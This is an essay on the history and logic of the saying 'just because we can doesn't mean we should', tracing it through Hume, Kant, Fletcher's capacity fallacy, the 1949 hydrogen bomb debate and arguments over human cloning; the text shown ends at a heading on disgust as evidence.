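# "Just because we can doesn't mean we should": the principle's history in technology ethics and its limits as a guide for AI development

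## What the saying claims and where it comes from

"Just because we can doesn't mean we should" is a common saying about technology. Its core claim is that being able to build something is not a sufficient reason to build it. People used versions of it in arguments over the hydrogen bomb, human cloning and genetic engineering, and they now use it in arguments over artificial intelligence. Few people would deny it outright, but it still turns up in bitter disputes because speakers mean at least four different things by it, and only one of them is beyond dispute.

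### Four readings

At minimum, the saying means that "we should do X" does not follow from "we can do X". One counterexample is enough to show this. A locksmith can open every front door on the street, but it does not follow that she should. Critics call the saying a truism because this reading is so hard to dispute. The reading also settles very little, because "it is not the case that we should" is weaker than "we should not", and many acts, such as painting a fence green, are neither required nor forbidden.

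On a stronger, existential reading, the saying means that there are some things we can do but should not. Weapons are the natural examples. Chemists can make nerve gas by the tonne, and almost every state has promised by treaty not to. Logic alone cannot establish this reading. It also requires a moral premise strong enough to show that building at least one of the things we can build is wrong and not merely optional. If every possible invention were harmless and none were necessary, the logical reading would still be true, but the existential reading would be false. Most people accept the existential reading for nerve gas, but that gives them no way to decide whether cloning, or anything else whose morality is disputed, is wrong.

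The saying can also be procedural advice to ask whether we should do something before we start. Medical researchers already follow a rule like this. Before they test a treatment on patients, they submit the plan to an ethics committee, which may well approve it. This procedural reading does not favour a yes or a no, but it needs an argument about timing. People who ask very early know little about the technology, while people who ask late have money, jobs and reputations that depend on a yes. Someone also has to decide who asks and whether a "no" would bind anybody. A review that could never end in refusal would technically follow this advice but be worth very little.

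Under the most demanding version, the presumptive one, nobody should build a technology until someone has justified building it. Most countries treat medicines this way, and a company may not sell a new drug until a regulator accepts its evidence. With chairs and phone apps, it is mostly up to objectors to make a case against them. If an honest inquiry ends in doubt, the procedural reading allows people to go ahead because they have done what it requires, but the presumptive reading does not.

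Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, objected to this shift in the burden of proof in his foreword to Fletcher's *The Ethics of Genetic Control* (1974). He wrote that although a few citizens are thieves, most of us do not have to prove in advance that we are innocent of stealing, while researchers increasingly face "a presumption of guilt". He complained that some bills of the day would forbid an act done as an experiment but ignore the same act done for profit or entertainment. He did not oppose all controls, and regarded review panels and consent certificates as important ones. The comparison with theft is imperfect because a thief usually does limited damage that a court can put right afterwards, while a presumption against building looks most reasonable where the damage would be vast or permanent. Still, he was right that a default of "no" is itself a policy with drawbacks.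 Anyone who wants that default has to defend it, and the logical reading of the saying does not help them do so.

### "Ought implies can", and the gap between "is" and "ought"

The saying is consistent with "ought implies can", a much older principle to which it sounds like a reply. Philosophers usually trace that principle to Immanuel Kant. It holds that people have a duty to do only what they are able to do, so a doctor who has no antidote has no duty to give one. Kant's principle makes ability a necessary condition of duty, while the logical reading of the saying denies that ability is a sufficient one.

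Together they dispose of a clipped form that people sometimes use, "just because we can, we shouldn't". Taken literally, this is an inference from ability to prohibition:

- If we can do X, then it is not the case that we should do X. (the weakest thing the clipped form could mean)
- If we should do X, then we can do X. (Kant's principle)
- So if we should do X, then it is not the case that we should do X.

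It follows that there is nothing we should do, including vaccinating children. The clipped form reverses the error that the saying warns against. It treats ability alone as a reason not to act, when ability alone is not a reason either way. Speakers probably mean that ability is the only reason anyone has offered for a project, and that it is a poor one. That can be a good objection to the case for building something, but a case against building it would need further reasons.

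Kant's principle also applies to the saying itself, because telling people that they should not build something assumes that they are able not to build it. *When means become ends*, an essay on how technology produces values, applies the principle to technology: if technology really determined what we do, we would have less responsibility for it, since we are responsible only for what we can do something about. The claim that nobody can stop technology is therefore a challenge to the stronger readings of the saying, not just an expression of despair.

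The standard explanation of why ability is not enough comes from David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he observed that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. "We can clone a sheep" is a statement about what is. No number of such statements implies that we should clone one without a further premise about what is worth doing or what people owe one another. A Gifford lecture, *‘Good’ and ‘Must’*, describes the same thought as a common reason for calling science value-free, namely that science can show how things are but not how they ought to be. The lecture also cautions that philosophers often treat the divide between fact and norm and the divide between fact and value as the same. They are not obviously the same, since two people can agree that a new vaccine would be a good thing and disagree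 about whether any particular laboratory must make it.

According to Georg Spielthenner, it is widely held that ethical reasoning derives its conclusions from ethical principles combined with statements of fact. His oldest example is Aristotle's: I should make something good; a house is something good; and so a house gets made. Without the first premise, the second gives no one a reason to build a house. Arguments for technologies have the same structure. "We can correct this gene" supports correcting it only when combined with a premise like "we should cure this disease if we can do it safely". The dispute then moves, as it should, to that premise and to whether the procedure is safe.

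The principle that "ought implies can" itself seems to cross Hume's gap. In *Ought-Implies-Can*, Charles Pigden finds the problem in the work of the moral philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that no factual conclusion follows from imperatives alone but also that ought implies can, which looks like a way of getting a factual "can" out of an "ought". The principle seems to break Hume's own rule too, because if we cannot do something, it follows that we have no duty to do it. One way out is to take "implies" loosely, so that a person who says "you ought to" merely assumes that you can. But the saying survives even if the implication is strict, because the principle only lets us infer from inability that there is no duty, and never from ability that there is one.

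### The technological imperative, from Ozbekhan to *Jurassic Park*

Critics of technology use the term "technological imperative" for the pressure, or the supposed duty, to build and use whatever has become technically possible. They are describing something more like a habit than an argument, since hardly anyone explicitly argues that we should build a thing because we can. It matters whether a critic means the pressure or the duty, because evidence can show how strong the pressure is in companies, armies and laboratories, but evidence of pressure can't establish a moral duty to build.

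Hasan Ozbekhan, a planning theorist, summed up the habit in *The Triumph of Technology*, a paper that the System Development Corporation published in 1967. Its subtitle, "'Can' Implies 'Ought'", reverses Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can". In Ozbekhan's diagnosis, people had come to see technology as triumphant, and planners let what was feasible decide what to aim for. *The Triumph of Technology* proposes that planners establish norms first and then assess what is feasible in light of them. Ozbekhan thought this would free policy from "expediency" and let people judge it by its "relevance".

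The reason for the procedural reading is that unless somebody asks about ends first, the list of feasible projects becomes the agenda. But it is hard to settle norms for things that do not exist yet, and people tend to worry in advance about the wrong things. For example, Lederberg wrote in his foreword to Fletcher's book that ten years earlier hardly anyone had predicted how far prenatal diagnosis of disease would develop, while many people were already telling stories about cloning and genetic surgery, which were still speculation in 1974. Asking questions early takes little effort, but somebody has to keep asking them as the technology changes.

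Joseph Fletcher himself, who taught medical ethics at the University of Virginia, had by then given the bad inference a name. In 1971, while discussing whether to redesign human beings genetically, he warned against the capacity fallacy, the notion that because we can do something we ought to. Beside it he set the necessity fallacy, the assumption that because we can do something we will. Fatalists, he remarked, do not bother to ask policy questions. The capacity fallacy answers the moral question too early, and the necessity fallacy makes it seem not worth asking. (A forecast that adds rivals and profits to the bare ability is a different argument, and a better one.)

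Fletcher, who coined the term "capacity fallacy", mostly wanted genetics to advance. He judged acts by their consequences, and he thought that cloning a child might be justifiable, for example to avoid a disease that affects only one sex. He objected to condemning whole classes of technique in advance, but he was equally unwilling to endorse them that way. He pointed out that cloning is defensible in carrots, but that this does not make it all right in babies. He wanted people to ask when it would be right and when it would be wrong. So a person can completely accept the logical reading of the saying and still favour most of what people use the saying to oppose.

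The Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto took up the imperative in 1990. He thought that technological determinists, who believe technology develops by its own internal laws, and voluntarists, who believe people can steer it by free choice, were each partly right. Technology influences what people value and how they behave, so it appears to issue commands. But these commands always depend on a value that the person already holds. Because cars exist, a family in a suburb without buses seems obliged to buy one, but only if they want to keep a job across town. Someone who rejects the underlying value need not obey, so Niiniluoto concluded that "can implies ought" is invalid. He later proposed a checklist for assessing new technologies in which effectiveness, the engineer's main concern, is only one of seven headings, along with others such as ecology, ethics and social effects.

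This seems logically right, and it applies Hume's gap to machines. It is less reassuring in practice, because some value premises are very hard to give up, such as wanting to eat or wanting not to lose a war. A command that depends on one of these will feel unconditional to the people who receive it. Niiniluoto also granted that the determinists are partly right. If technology shapes values, a command may get its force from a value that earlier technology helped to produce. The suburban family wants the job across town partly because cars made it possible to live so far from it.

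Most people know the idea from Steven Spielberg's film *Jurassic Park* (1993). A businessman named John Hammond has cloned dinosaurs for a theme park, and the mathematician Ian Malcolm tells him that his scientists, absorbed in whether they could, "didn't stop to think if they should". His complaint is procedural, that nobody asked the question. In David Koepp's script of December 1992, Malcolm then gives a rough version of Hume's argument, saying that science can make a nuclear reactor but can't tell us not to build it. Hammond has two replies. He says nobody would object if he had recreated condors, which are nearly extinct, and he asks how anyone could "stand in the light of discovery and not act". The second reply is the technological imperative in its pure form. The first is a better argument, and it moves Malcolm from the procedural reading to the existential one, because he now has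 to say what is wrong with recreating dinosaurs in particular. He answers that nature selected dinosaurs for extinction, whereas human beings destroy species by cutting down forests and building dams.

The famous line seems to come from a later draft of the *Jurassic Park* screenplay, not from Michael Crichton, who wrote the novel. Crichton's screenplay of January 1991 lacks the lunchtime quarrel in which Malcolm says the line in the film, and his later criticism is that nobody can control the animals. The line appears in David Koepp's draft of June 1992. Credit for it is not quite certain, because No Film School's *Learn Scope and Scale From the 'Jurassic Park' Script PDFs* also lists a March 1992 draft by Malia Scotch Marmo. Washington State University's notes on the film credit the screenplay to Crichton and Koepp jointly, while Koepp's own archive credits Koepp alone.

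The idea, though, comes from Crichton's novel *Jurassic Park* (1990), in which Malcolm complains that scientists are "focused on whether they can do something" and never stop to ask if they should. He adds a motive that the film line leaves out, which is that scientists dismiss the question as pointless "because if they don't do it, somebody else will", so each tries to get there first. In Fletcher's terms, Malcolm's scientists don't ask whether they should because they have already accepted the necessity fallacy.

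## The view that some things should never be built: the hydrogen bomb

*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) found that virtually none of the scientists who made the atomic bomb challenged the project before Germany's defeat in May 1945. The best-known exception is Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Los Alamos laboratory in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb of its own. Most of the others who objected did so in the summer of 1945, over how the government might use the bomb on Japan. In June a committee in Chicago under the physicist James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the weapon in an uninhabited place first. In July the physicist Leo Szilard and about seventy colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use it unless Japan had refused publicly announced terms of surrender. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints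 testimony from 1954 in which Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, said of the bomb, "I do not think anybody opposed making it", and recalled advising that exploding one "as a firecracker over a desert" was unlikely to impress anyone.

The main argument over the hydrogen bomb took place before the weapon existed. An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei such as uranium, while a hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to start the fusion of light ones. Physicists had worked on the idea, which they called "the Super", since 1942, and at first they raised no moral objection. In June 1945 Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who formed the government's scientific panel, recommended developing it. After Hiroshima they turned against it. Compton wrote in September that they would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won through the human disaster that the Super would cause.

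Compton's letter comes close to a prohibition, meaning a decision never to build something, regardless of later evidence. He named the worst consequence of refusing and accepted it. But even he suggested reconsidering in ten years, when an international government might have made the weapon safe or unnecessary. By 1948, when relations with Moscow were much worse, he wanted the United States to build it first.

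### What the committee told the government

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, sooner than most officials in Washington expected. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, called for a "quantum jump". He wanted an effort to build the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, on the scale of the wartime project if necessary. The commission asked its scientific advisers whether it was doing enough for the country's defence and whether it should start an all-out programme to build the Super. It also asked whether the country would use such a weapon, and whether one would be worth two, five or fifty existing bombs.

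The advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), replied on 30 October after a weekend of meetings chaired by Oppenheimer. On the first question, they wanted the commission to do more. They recommended studying how to produce more uranium and plutonium, and favoured atomic weapons for the battlefield and a "booster", an atomic bomb strengthened with a little fusion fuel. None of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority programme for the Super, though they did not oppose nuclear weapons in general.

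The committee members opposed building the bomb even though they thought it could probably be built. They wrote that nobody could find out whether a design worked without building and exploding it, which might take many tests, but they gave "an imaginative and concerted attack" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. This makes the report an unusually good test of the saying, since it is easy to renounce something you expect to fail at. The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden and had sent a letter. He deplored the prospect of a huge effort but was "unable to come to the conclusion that we should not". His position shows that seeing no good reason to build something is far from concluding that it should not be built.

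The committee members who attended based their argument on the weapon's scale. The Super would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb and devastate 20 to 100 times the area. The physicist Lee DuBridge, a committee member, explained in a later letter that the area destroyed grows only as the two-thirds power of the energy, so a thousandfold increase in energy gives a hundredfold increase in area. Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi put that area at between 150 and about 1,000 square miles. The bomb's design set no upper limit on its power, because deuterium, the heavy hydrogen used as fuel, is cheap and designers could keep adding it. The only limit was how much an aircraft could carry, and a ship could deliver a larger bomb.

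The committee saw no chance that small hydrogen bombs would be an economical alternative to atomic ones, so the reason to build a Super was to devastate a vast area with one bomb. Such a weapon could not be confined to a factory or an air base, so using it would mean killing enormous numbers of civilians. The members knew of no peaceful use that might outweigh that harm.

Part of the committee's case against ever building the hydrogen bomb rested on the weapon's expected size, which left it open to challenge once engineers made smaller ones. Most nuclear warheads today are thermonuclear, but their yields are well under a megaton, far below what the committee had in mind.

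The horror of using the weapon is also not enough to show that building it is wrong, because people build deterrents in the hope of not using them. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told the committee that the Super's chief value would be "psychological". When the chairman of the 1954 hearing asked Oppenheimer when he had developed strong moral convictions about the hydrogen bomb, he said it was when he realised that "we would tend to use any weapon we had". He agreed that building a weapon is sharply different from committing to use it, but thought the country had not kept the two separate in practice. His case against building the bomb therefore rested on a prediction that governments would tend to use it. No state has yet used a hydrogen bomb in war, which is some evidence against the prediction, though its use in even one war would prove him right.

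### The two annexes

All eight members agreed that it would be wrong "at the present moment" to begin an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. They disagreed about what the United States should promise, so they attached two separate statements.

Six of them, including Oppenheimer, DuBridge and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote, "We believe a super bomb should never be produced." They judged that its dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage". The Super might become "a weapon of genocide", and they expected owning it to turn world opinion against the United States. They argued that an American Super would not deter the Soviets from building their own, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs could answer a Soviet attack about as well. The United States could set an example by refusing to build it, and put some limit on "the totality of war".

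A weighing like this supports "never" only if no later fact could change the result, and the six do not seem to have been that sure. In their next sentence, they wrote that mankind would be better off without a demonstration of the weapon "until the present climate of world opinion changes". Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed an exchange from the 1954 hearing in which a questioner pressed Oppenheimer on whether he had opposed the Super "at any time". He answered that the committee had told the commission this "could not be an unqualified and permanent opposition". He had reasons to soften his position by then, with his security clearance at stake, but the six had already written "until" in 1949.

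Fermi and Rabi opposed the Super on principle, without weighing its advantages against its dangers. They thought that no ethics which grants a human being "a certain individuality and dignity", even in an enemy country, could justify using it. Because its destructiveness had no limit, they argued, its very existence was a danger to humanity, and it was "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to announce that starting the programme was "wrong on fundamental ethical principles", and wrote that he could at the same time invite other nations to join a solemn pledge not to build such weapons. They thought the pledge would not need inspectors, because American instruments would very probably detect any test, and the United States could retaliate with atomic bombs if another country broke the pledge.

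It is hard to tell whether Fermi and Rabi's position was a prohibition or a conditional restraint, a decision not to proceed until stated conditions are met. They named no circumstances in which the United States might go ahead. They also counted the atomic stockpile as an adequate reply to the "production or use" of a Super, which suggests that a Soviet bomb need not change the decision. But according to the main report, which Oppenheimer signed for the whole committee, some members wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet government's response. The other six wanted an unqualified commitment, so those members must have been Fermi and Rabi. The commission understood them the same way. Its chairman, Lilienthal (1949), in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, told Truman that two advisers would hold back "only upon condition that Soviet Russia gives its pledge".

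Fermi and Rabi's policy was therefore conditional restraint, but they defended it with a principle that sounds absolute. An act that is wrong on principle does not usually become permissible because somebody else refuses to promise not to do it. The best way to reconcile the policy with the principle is to stress their word "initiate". Perhaps they thought it wrong to start this race but permissible to follow a rival into it, much as people distinguish between throwing the first punch and hitting back. That matches the word, but it does not fit easily with calling the weapon evil in any light, because the second Super would be as destructive as the first. Galison and Bernstein object that neither group explained itself properly. If atomic bombs were enough for retaliation, it is unclear why a Soviet refusal should have mattered. Unlike Fermi and Rabi, the six had defended a nearly absolute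 policy with a reason that depends on circumstances.

The five commissioners divided as well. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised Truman against the Super "at this time". Smyth added that a decision against it would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed, and that the country might need to review its refusal early if new negotiations failed. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow in secret about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to build the Super if that failed and the military agreed. Dean and Fermi both made the decision depend on the Soviet response. But Fermi wanted to begin by publicly calling the weapon wrong, while Dean thought that publicly renouncing it would give the Soviets a possible monopoly and shake Western European allies' confidence.

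### The case for building it

The physicist Edward Teller had argued for the hydrogen bomb more consistently than anyone. He set out his reasons in a letter to Fermi on 31 October 1945, a few weeks after Fermi's panel had come out against it. If the weapon was possible, he wrote, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and Americans could only delay it by some years. He called moral opposition "a fallacy". He also thought that knowledge of the weapon would help international control, since governments would negotiate on a firmer basis if they understood the full danger. He thought the people who wanted to put the subject off were the ones ignoring the terrible consequences.

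Teller's letter comes close to Fletcher's necessity fallacy, but by 1949 he and his allies could point to a particular rival. Lawrence and another Berkeley physicist, Luis Alvarez, told Senator Brien McMahon, chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy, that the Soviets might already be ahead. They noted that Pyotr Kapitza, a leading expert on the light elements, was Russian, and argued that the Soviets had every incentive to go straight for a bigger weapon because they would find it hard to match the American output of atomic bombs. The two men said they feared, for the first time in their experience, that America could lose a war. Teller wrote to colleagues at Los Alamos that if the Russians demonstrated a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless".

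Strauss thought the United States had a duty to build the bomb. He told Truman that the country "must be as completely armed as any possible enemy", and that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give up a weapon on moral grounds. On this view, the committee's example of restraint gambled with other people's lives, because the citizens of an outgunned country would suffer for their advisers' moral scruples. Niels Bohr made a similar point to the physicist John Wheeler, who then went to Los Alamos. Bohr asked him whether he imagined that Europe would be free of Soviet control without the bomb.

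McMahon disputed the claim that the Super belonged in a moral category of its own. By his figures, conventional raids on Hamburg had killed 135,000 people and a single fire raid on Tokyo 85,000, while the Hiroshima bomb had killed 65,000. He argued that 143 atomic bombs might scorch the same 1,000 square miles as one Super, and he could not see why it mattered whether the killing took hours or weeks. He also did not think that owning the weapon would damage America's moral position, provided the country offered to give it up in exchange for an enforceable system of control.

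This objection was a serious problem for people who had just recommended improving the atomic arsenal. DuBridge replied that one need not call the atomic bomb moral and the Super immoral. If the country's moral position was already bad, he asked, "why not make it better rather than worse?" The answer is sensible, but it weakens the case for an absolute ban. The annex DuBridge had signed put the Super "in a totally different category", while his reply treats the difference as one of degree. A difference of degree can justify rejecting the Super, but a further argument is needed to show that it should never be built.

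In 1950, after Truman's decision, Teller wrote to recruit physicists. He said that their job was to find out how nature works and how its laws can serve people, and that the public and its representatives should decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb. He had a point, since nobody had elected the General Advisory Committee. But Teller had himself lobbied members of Congress for the Super in 1949, and secrecy left the public little chance to decide anything. Albert Einstein argued instead that scientists and engineers carry "a particularly heavy responsibility" because weapons of mass destruction depend on their work.

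### Truman's decision and the "technically sweet" design

Truman asked Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson to advise him. Acheson had already heard Oppenheimer's case and did not understand how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. On 31 January 1950, in a seven-minute meeting, Truman approved the programme. A poll from around that date found 73 per cent of the public in favour and 18 per cent against, though about half of those asked would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviets first. In March, after the physicist Klaus Fuchs turned out to have spied for Moscow at Los Alamos, Truman secretly ordered preparations for mass production.

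At that point nobody knew how to make a hydrogen bomb. During 1950 Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam calculated that the fusion reaction in the existing design would probably die out. Earlier designs used an atomic bomb to heat the fusion fuel. Early in 1951, Teller and Ulam proposed first compressing the fuel to very high density with the X-rays that the atomic bomb gives off. The United States tested a device based on this idea on 1 November 1952, and it exploded with the force of 10 million tons of TNT. A Soviet bomb tested in August 1953 drew part of its energy from fusion but yielded only a few hundred thousand tons. The Soviets tested their first true superbomb, of a few million tons, in November 1955.

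By then many of the opponents had joined in. Fermi, Rabi and Hans Bethe, a physicist who in February 1950 had called developing the weapon "morally wrong and unwise", all worked on it at least part of the time. Oppenheimer was asked about his own change of mind at the 1954 hearing, which the commission held after suspending his clearance, partly over the hydrogen bomb. He answered: "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, later echoed this explanation when talking about AI. Oppenheimer added that people argue about what to do with it only after they have had their technical success. Three days later he said that the 1949 programme had been "a tortured thing", so you could argue that you did not want the weapon even if you could have it. The 1951 design, he said, was "technically so sweet that you could not argue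 about that", and once he saw how to do it, he felt that "one had to at least make the thing".

Taken at face value, this is Fletcher's capacity fallacy, coming from a man who had signed a statement that the weapon should never exist. The new design resolved none of the moral objections. If anything, it strengthened them, because a weapon that might slaughter millions is more dangerous when it works. The chairman of the hearing raised roughly this point when he asked Oppenheimer whether his concern had grown as the bomb became more practicable. Oppenheimer replied that the opposite was nearer the truth. His position is also hard to reconcile with his statement at the same hearing that "lack of feasibility is not the ground" for the committee's advice in 1949. Either feasibility had mattered more to him in 1949 than he admitted, or he was swayed by the beauty of the solution, which was not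 a reason to change his mind.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the phrase. Oppenheimer was defending himself against the charge of having obstructed the bomb, so he had an interest in sounding enthusiastic about it after 1951. Yet in 1952, when he already had the design he called sweet, he sat on a State Department panel that tried to stop the first test in the hope of an agreement with Moscow. He had also wavered earlier, writing to Conant nine days before the committee's report that "it would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". Lilienthal credited much of the result to Conant's firmness.

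Bethe gave a better argument for changing one's mind. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he told the hearing that he began work in the summer of 1950 mainly in the hope of proving the bomb impossible, which he thought would have made the United States safest. When the 1951 idea made the bomb look likely to work, he wanted his country to have it "first and as soon as possible". Here too a new "can" changes a "should", but through the premise that if the Americans could build the bomb, so could the Soviets. The argument therefore avoids the capacity fallacy, and whether it is a good one depends on how dangerous it would have been to come second.

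### Could the United States have refrained?

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought the United States would have been quite safe if the Soviets had built the hydrogen bomb first. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York (1975) imagined that Truman had taken the committee's advice, speeding up work on atomic bombs and the booster but not developing the hydrogen bomb. He then assumed that the Soviets had developed it anyway, and asked how bad things could have become.

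In York's worst plausible case, the Soviets test their partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and their true superbomb in November 1955, as they did in reality. Alarmed by the first test, the United States starts its own crash programme. The real American programme took just under three years from Truman's decision to the first explosion. At the same pace, a programme begun in August 1953 would have reached that point in April 1956. York thought it might have gone faster, because computers had improved and the booster tests would have supplied data. The United States would therefore have trailed by a few months at most, which would have mattered little because it takes several years to get from a first test to a large stock of weapons. In the meantime, it would have had its many atomic bombs, including a type tested in November 1952 with a yield of 500,000 tons of TNT.

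York thought a different course of events more likely. Soviet scientists had learned from the American test of 1952 that a much better design existed, and the fallout may have given them clues about it. Without the test, he guessed, they would have needed some years longer, and the United States would still have tested first. The weapon might even have been avoided altogether if the delay had lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin, were both in power. York gave this "much less than an even chance" but thought it worth a small risk.

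York's weakest assumption is his guess about how much the Soviets owed to the American test. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and gone ahead anyway. Oppenheimer had come to a similar view by 1954, when he said that stopping the Russians "probably lay wholly beyond our power". This weakens York's hope that the bomb could have been avoided, but not his worst case, which already assumes that the Soviets would not have been delayed.

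The worst case assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the Americans would have found the right design on schedule. Bethe believed that Teller and Ulam's idea came from "a series of accidents" and that nobody could have predicted when it would occur. If so, a programme that began in 1953 might have struggled for years while the Soviets built up a stockpile. Teller, the bomb's chief advocate, thought that the idea followed naturally from earlier work. If he was right, York's timetable would be much safer and the case for restraint stronger.

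In both of York's alternative worlds, the United States waits for the Soviets to move and then builds a hydrogen bomb. His argument therefore supports conditional restraint more than it supports "never". To defend the majority's conclusion, he would have to show that the country could have gone without the Super even after Moscow had one. He believed it could, because atomic bombs could have done enough damage. DuBridge likewise reckoned that thirty atomic bombs could probably destroy any realistic target as well as one Super. But the Joint Chiefs had called a Soviet monopoly "intolerable" largely because of its effect on the morale of Americans and their allies, and York's comparison of test dates and explosive yields does not address that fear.

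## The view that some acts wrong the person made: human cloning

Unlike opponents of the hydrogen bomb, who spoke for the people it might kill, opponents of human cloning speak mainly for a child who does not exist yet. They think cloning would wrong the person it creates, and many would think so even if the child were perfectly healthy.

To clone a mammal, scientists remove the nucleus, which holds almost all the DNA, from an unfertilised egg and replace it with the nucleus of an ordinary body cell from the animal they want to copy. If the egg resets the new DNA to an embryonic state, it begins to divide, and they transfer the embryo to a surrogate mother. The offspring is a younger twin of the donor, nearly but not quite identical because a little DNA outside the nucleus comes from the egg. In 1996 Ian Wilmut and his colleagues at the Roslin Institute in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep,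 the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Leon Kass (1998) reports in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* that the team transferred 277 nuclei, implanted 29 embryos and got one live lamb.

### Ramsey and the experiment nobody may run

People were arguing about human cloning decades before Dolly the sheep. In 1966 Lederberg suggested that cloning could preserve superior sets of genes, and Fletcher welcomed the idea. Paul Ramsey, a Protestant theologian at Princeton, attacked it in *Fabricated Man* (1970), writing that there may be "some things that men should never do".

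Ramsey's case was partly religious. He held that nobody should separate having children from the physical love of a couple, which ruled out artificial insemination by a donor as well as cloning. According to Baumiller (1971), in *Book Review of Fabricated Man*, Ramsey believed that some things are worse than disease, death and even the extinction of the human species, so there may be means that people must refuse even if using them would prevent all three.

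His other argument does not depend on theology. Doctors may experiment on a person who consents, or on a patient whom the treatment might help. A child who has not been conceived cannot consent and has no illness to treat. Yet the only way to find out whether a new method of making children is safe in human beings is to make children with it. Writing about in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in 1972, Ramsey concluded that "we cannot morally get to know how to perfect this technique", as The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* recounts in a 2015 case against cloning.

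Doctors went ahead with IVF anyway, and the first IVF baby was born in 1978. More than ten million have followed, most of them healthy. The New Atlantis argues that the early experiments were still wrong, quoting the physician Henry Beecher's rule that an experiment is "ethical or not in its inception". The rule is sound, since a surgeon who operates drunk has done wrong even if the patient recovers. But anyone who accepts both the rule and Ramsey's argument must conclude that nobody should ever have tried IVF, which few people now believe.

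The President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002) answers this difficulty by distinguishing cloning from IVF. The Council, which Kass chaired and which advised George W. Bush, pointed out that IVF only brings egg and sperm together, after which a natural process takes over. Cloning requires scientists to reprogramme the DNA of an adult cell, and success in one species is weak evidence that it will work in another. This is a real difference, but it changes Ramsey's argument. He had said that nobody may run the first experiment, while the Council's distinction makes its permissibility depend on how dangerous it would be.

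### Identity, manufacture and despotism

Kass, who trained as a physician and biochemist, had opposed human cloning since 1967. He published the first version of his essay a few months after the news of Dolly, and tried to explain what would be wrong with cloning even if it worked.

Kass thought that a cloned girl would struggle to have an identity of her own. She would have "a genotype that has already lived", and people would always compare her with the original. If her mother were the donor, she would also be her mother's genetic twin. Kass borrowed an example from the bioethicist James Nelson about a girl cloned from her mother. She wants to know her father, so she looks for her mother's father, who thought he had finished raising children.

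The obvious reply is that identical twins share their genes and still grow into different people. The President's Council on Bioethics answered that twins start life together, so neither can see in advance how the other's life turns out. A clone would have a preview of hers, perhaps including the illness that kills her. The members agreed that genes do not settle how a life goes, but said the child's own view of it was what mattered. The harm would then depend largely on a false belief, which parents could try to correct. Kass himself mentions the burden on a son who has his father's name, and nobody wants to ban naming sons after their fathers. A clone's burden might be much heavier, but there is no evidence either way because no human clones exist.

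Kass also noticed that people who say genes are not identity still insist that nobody should be cloned without consent. If a clone of the basketball player Michael Jordan would not be Michael Jordan, he asked, why should Jordan mind? But if a clinic stole a man's sperm and used it, he could reasonably object without believing that the resulting child would be him. He might not want to become a father without being asked.

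Kass's second argument is that cloning turns procreation into manufacture. Parents who conceive in the usual way give life to a child "by what we are", whereas cloners do so by what they "intend and design". Kass holds that a maker stands above the thing he makes, so the child would not begin life as her parents' equal. The Council made the same argument, though it admitted that choosing an existing set of genes is not yet designing a new one. An opponent can also reply that children are equal because they are persons, however they were conceived. The Council acknowledged that some children are conceived in rape, and no one thinks they have a lower standing. Kass's better point is that people who order a child to a specification may come to treat her as a product. Whether they would depends on the parents and can't be inferred from the method of conception.

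The third argument, which Kass thought perhaps the most important, is that cloning is a form of despotism. Couples who have a child agree to accept whoever arrives. Most parents have hopes for their children, he wrote, but "cloning parents will have expectations". He thought the parents' control might be mild in some families but would always be there.

John Robertson, a law professor at the University of Texas, defended cloning as part of the freedom to reproduce. People already use donated sperm and eggs and screen embryos for disease, so he saw cloning as one more step. His strongest case is a man who produces no sperm and whose wife wants to bear a child related to one of them. This couple is not trying to copy anyone's talents. The New Atlantis discusses a similar case from the philosopher Allen Buchanan, whose student said that if she wanted a child and had no partner, she would consider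 cloning, provided it was safe.

Kass replied that the right to reproduce protects people from interference, such as forced sterilisation, but does not entitle them to a child by any means available. Communities already forbid the sale of babies. He also attacked Robertson's principle that parents may act to make sure a child is healthy and has "good chances in life", because it could justify making a child eight feet tall, which would probably improve the child's chances. The example shows that Robertson's principle needs a limit, but he might find one in Kass's own view, which did not object in principle to treating genetic disease in embryos. The example also doesn't show that the infertile couple are despots. Kass imagined their doctor talking them into a better genome from a catalogue, which is possible, but a law could ban the catalogue and leave the couple alone.

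### Whether disgust is evidence

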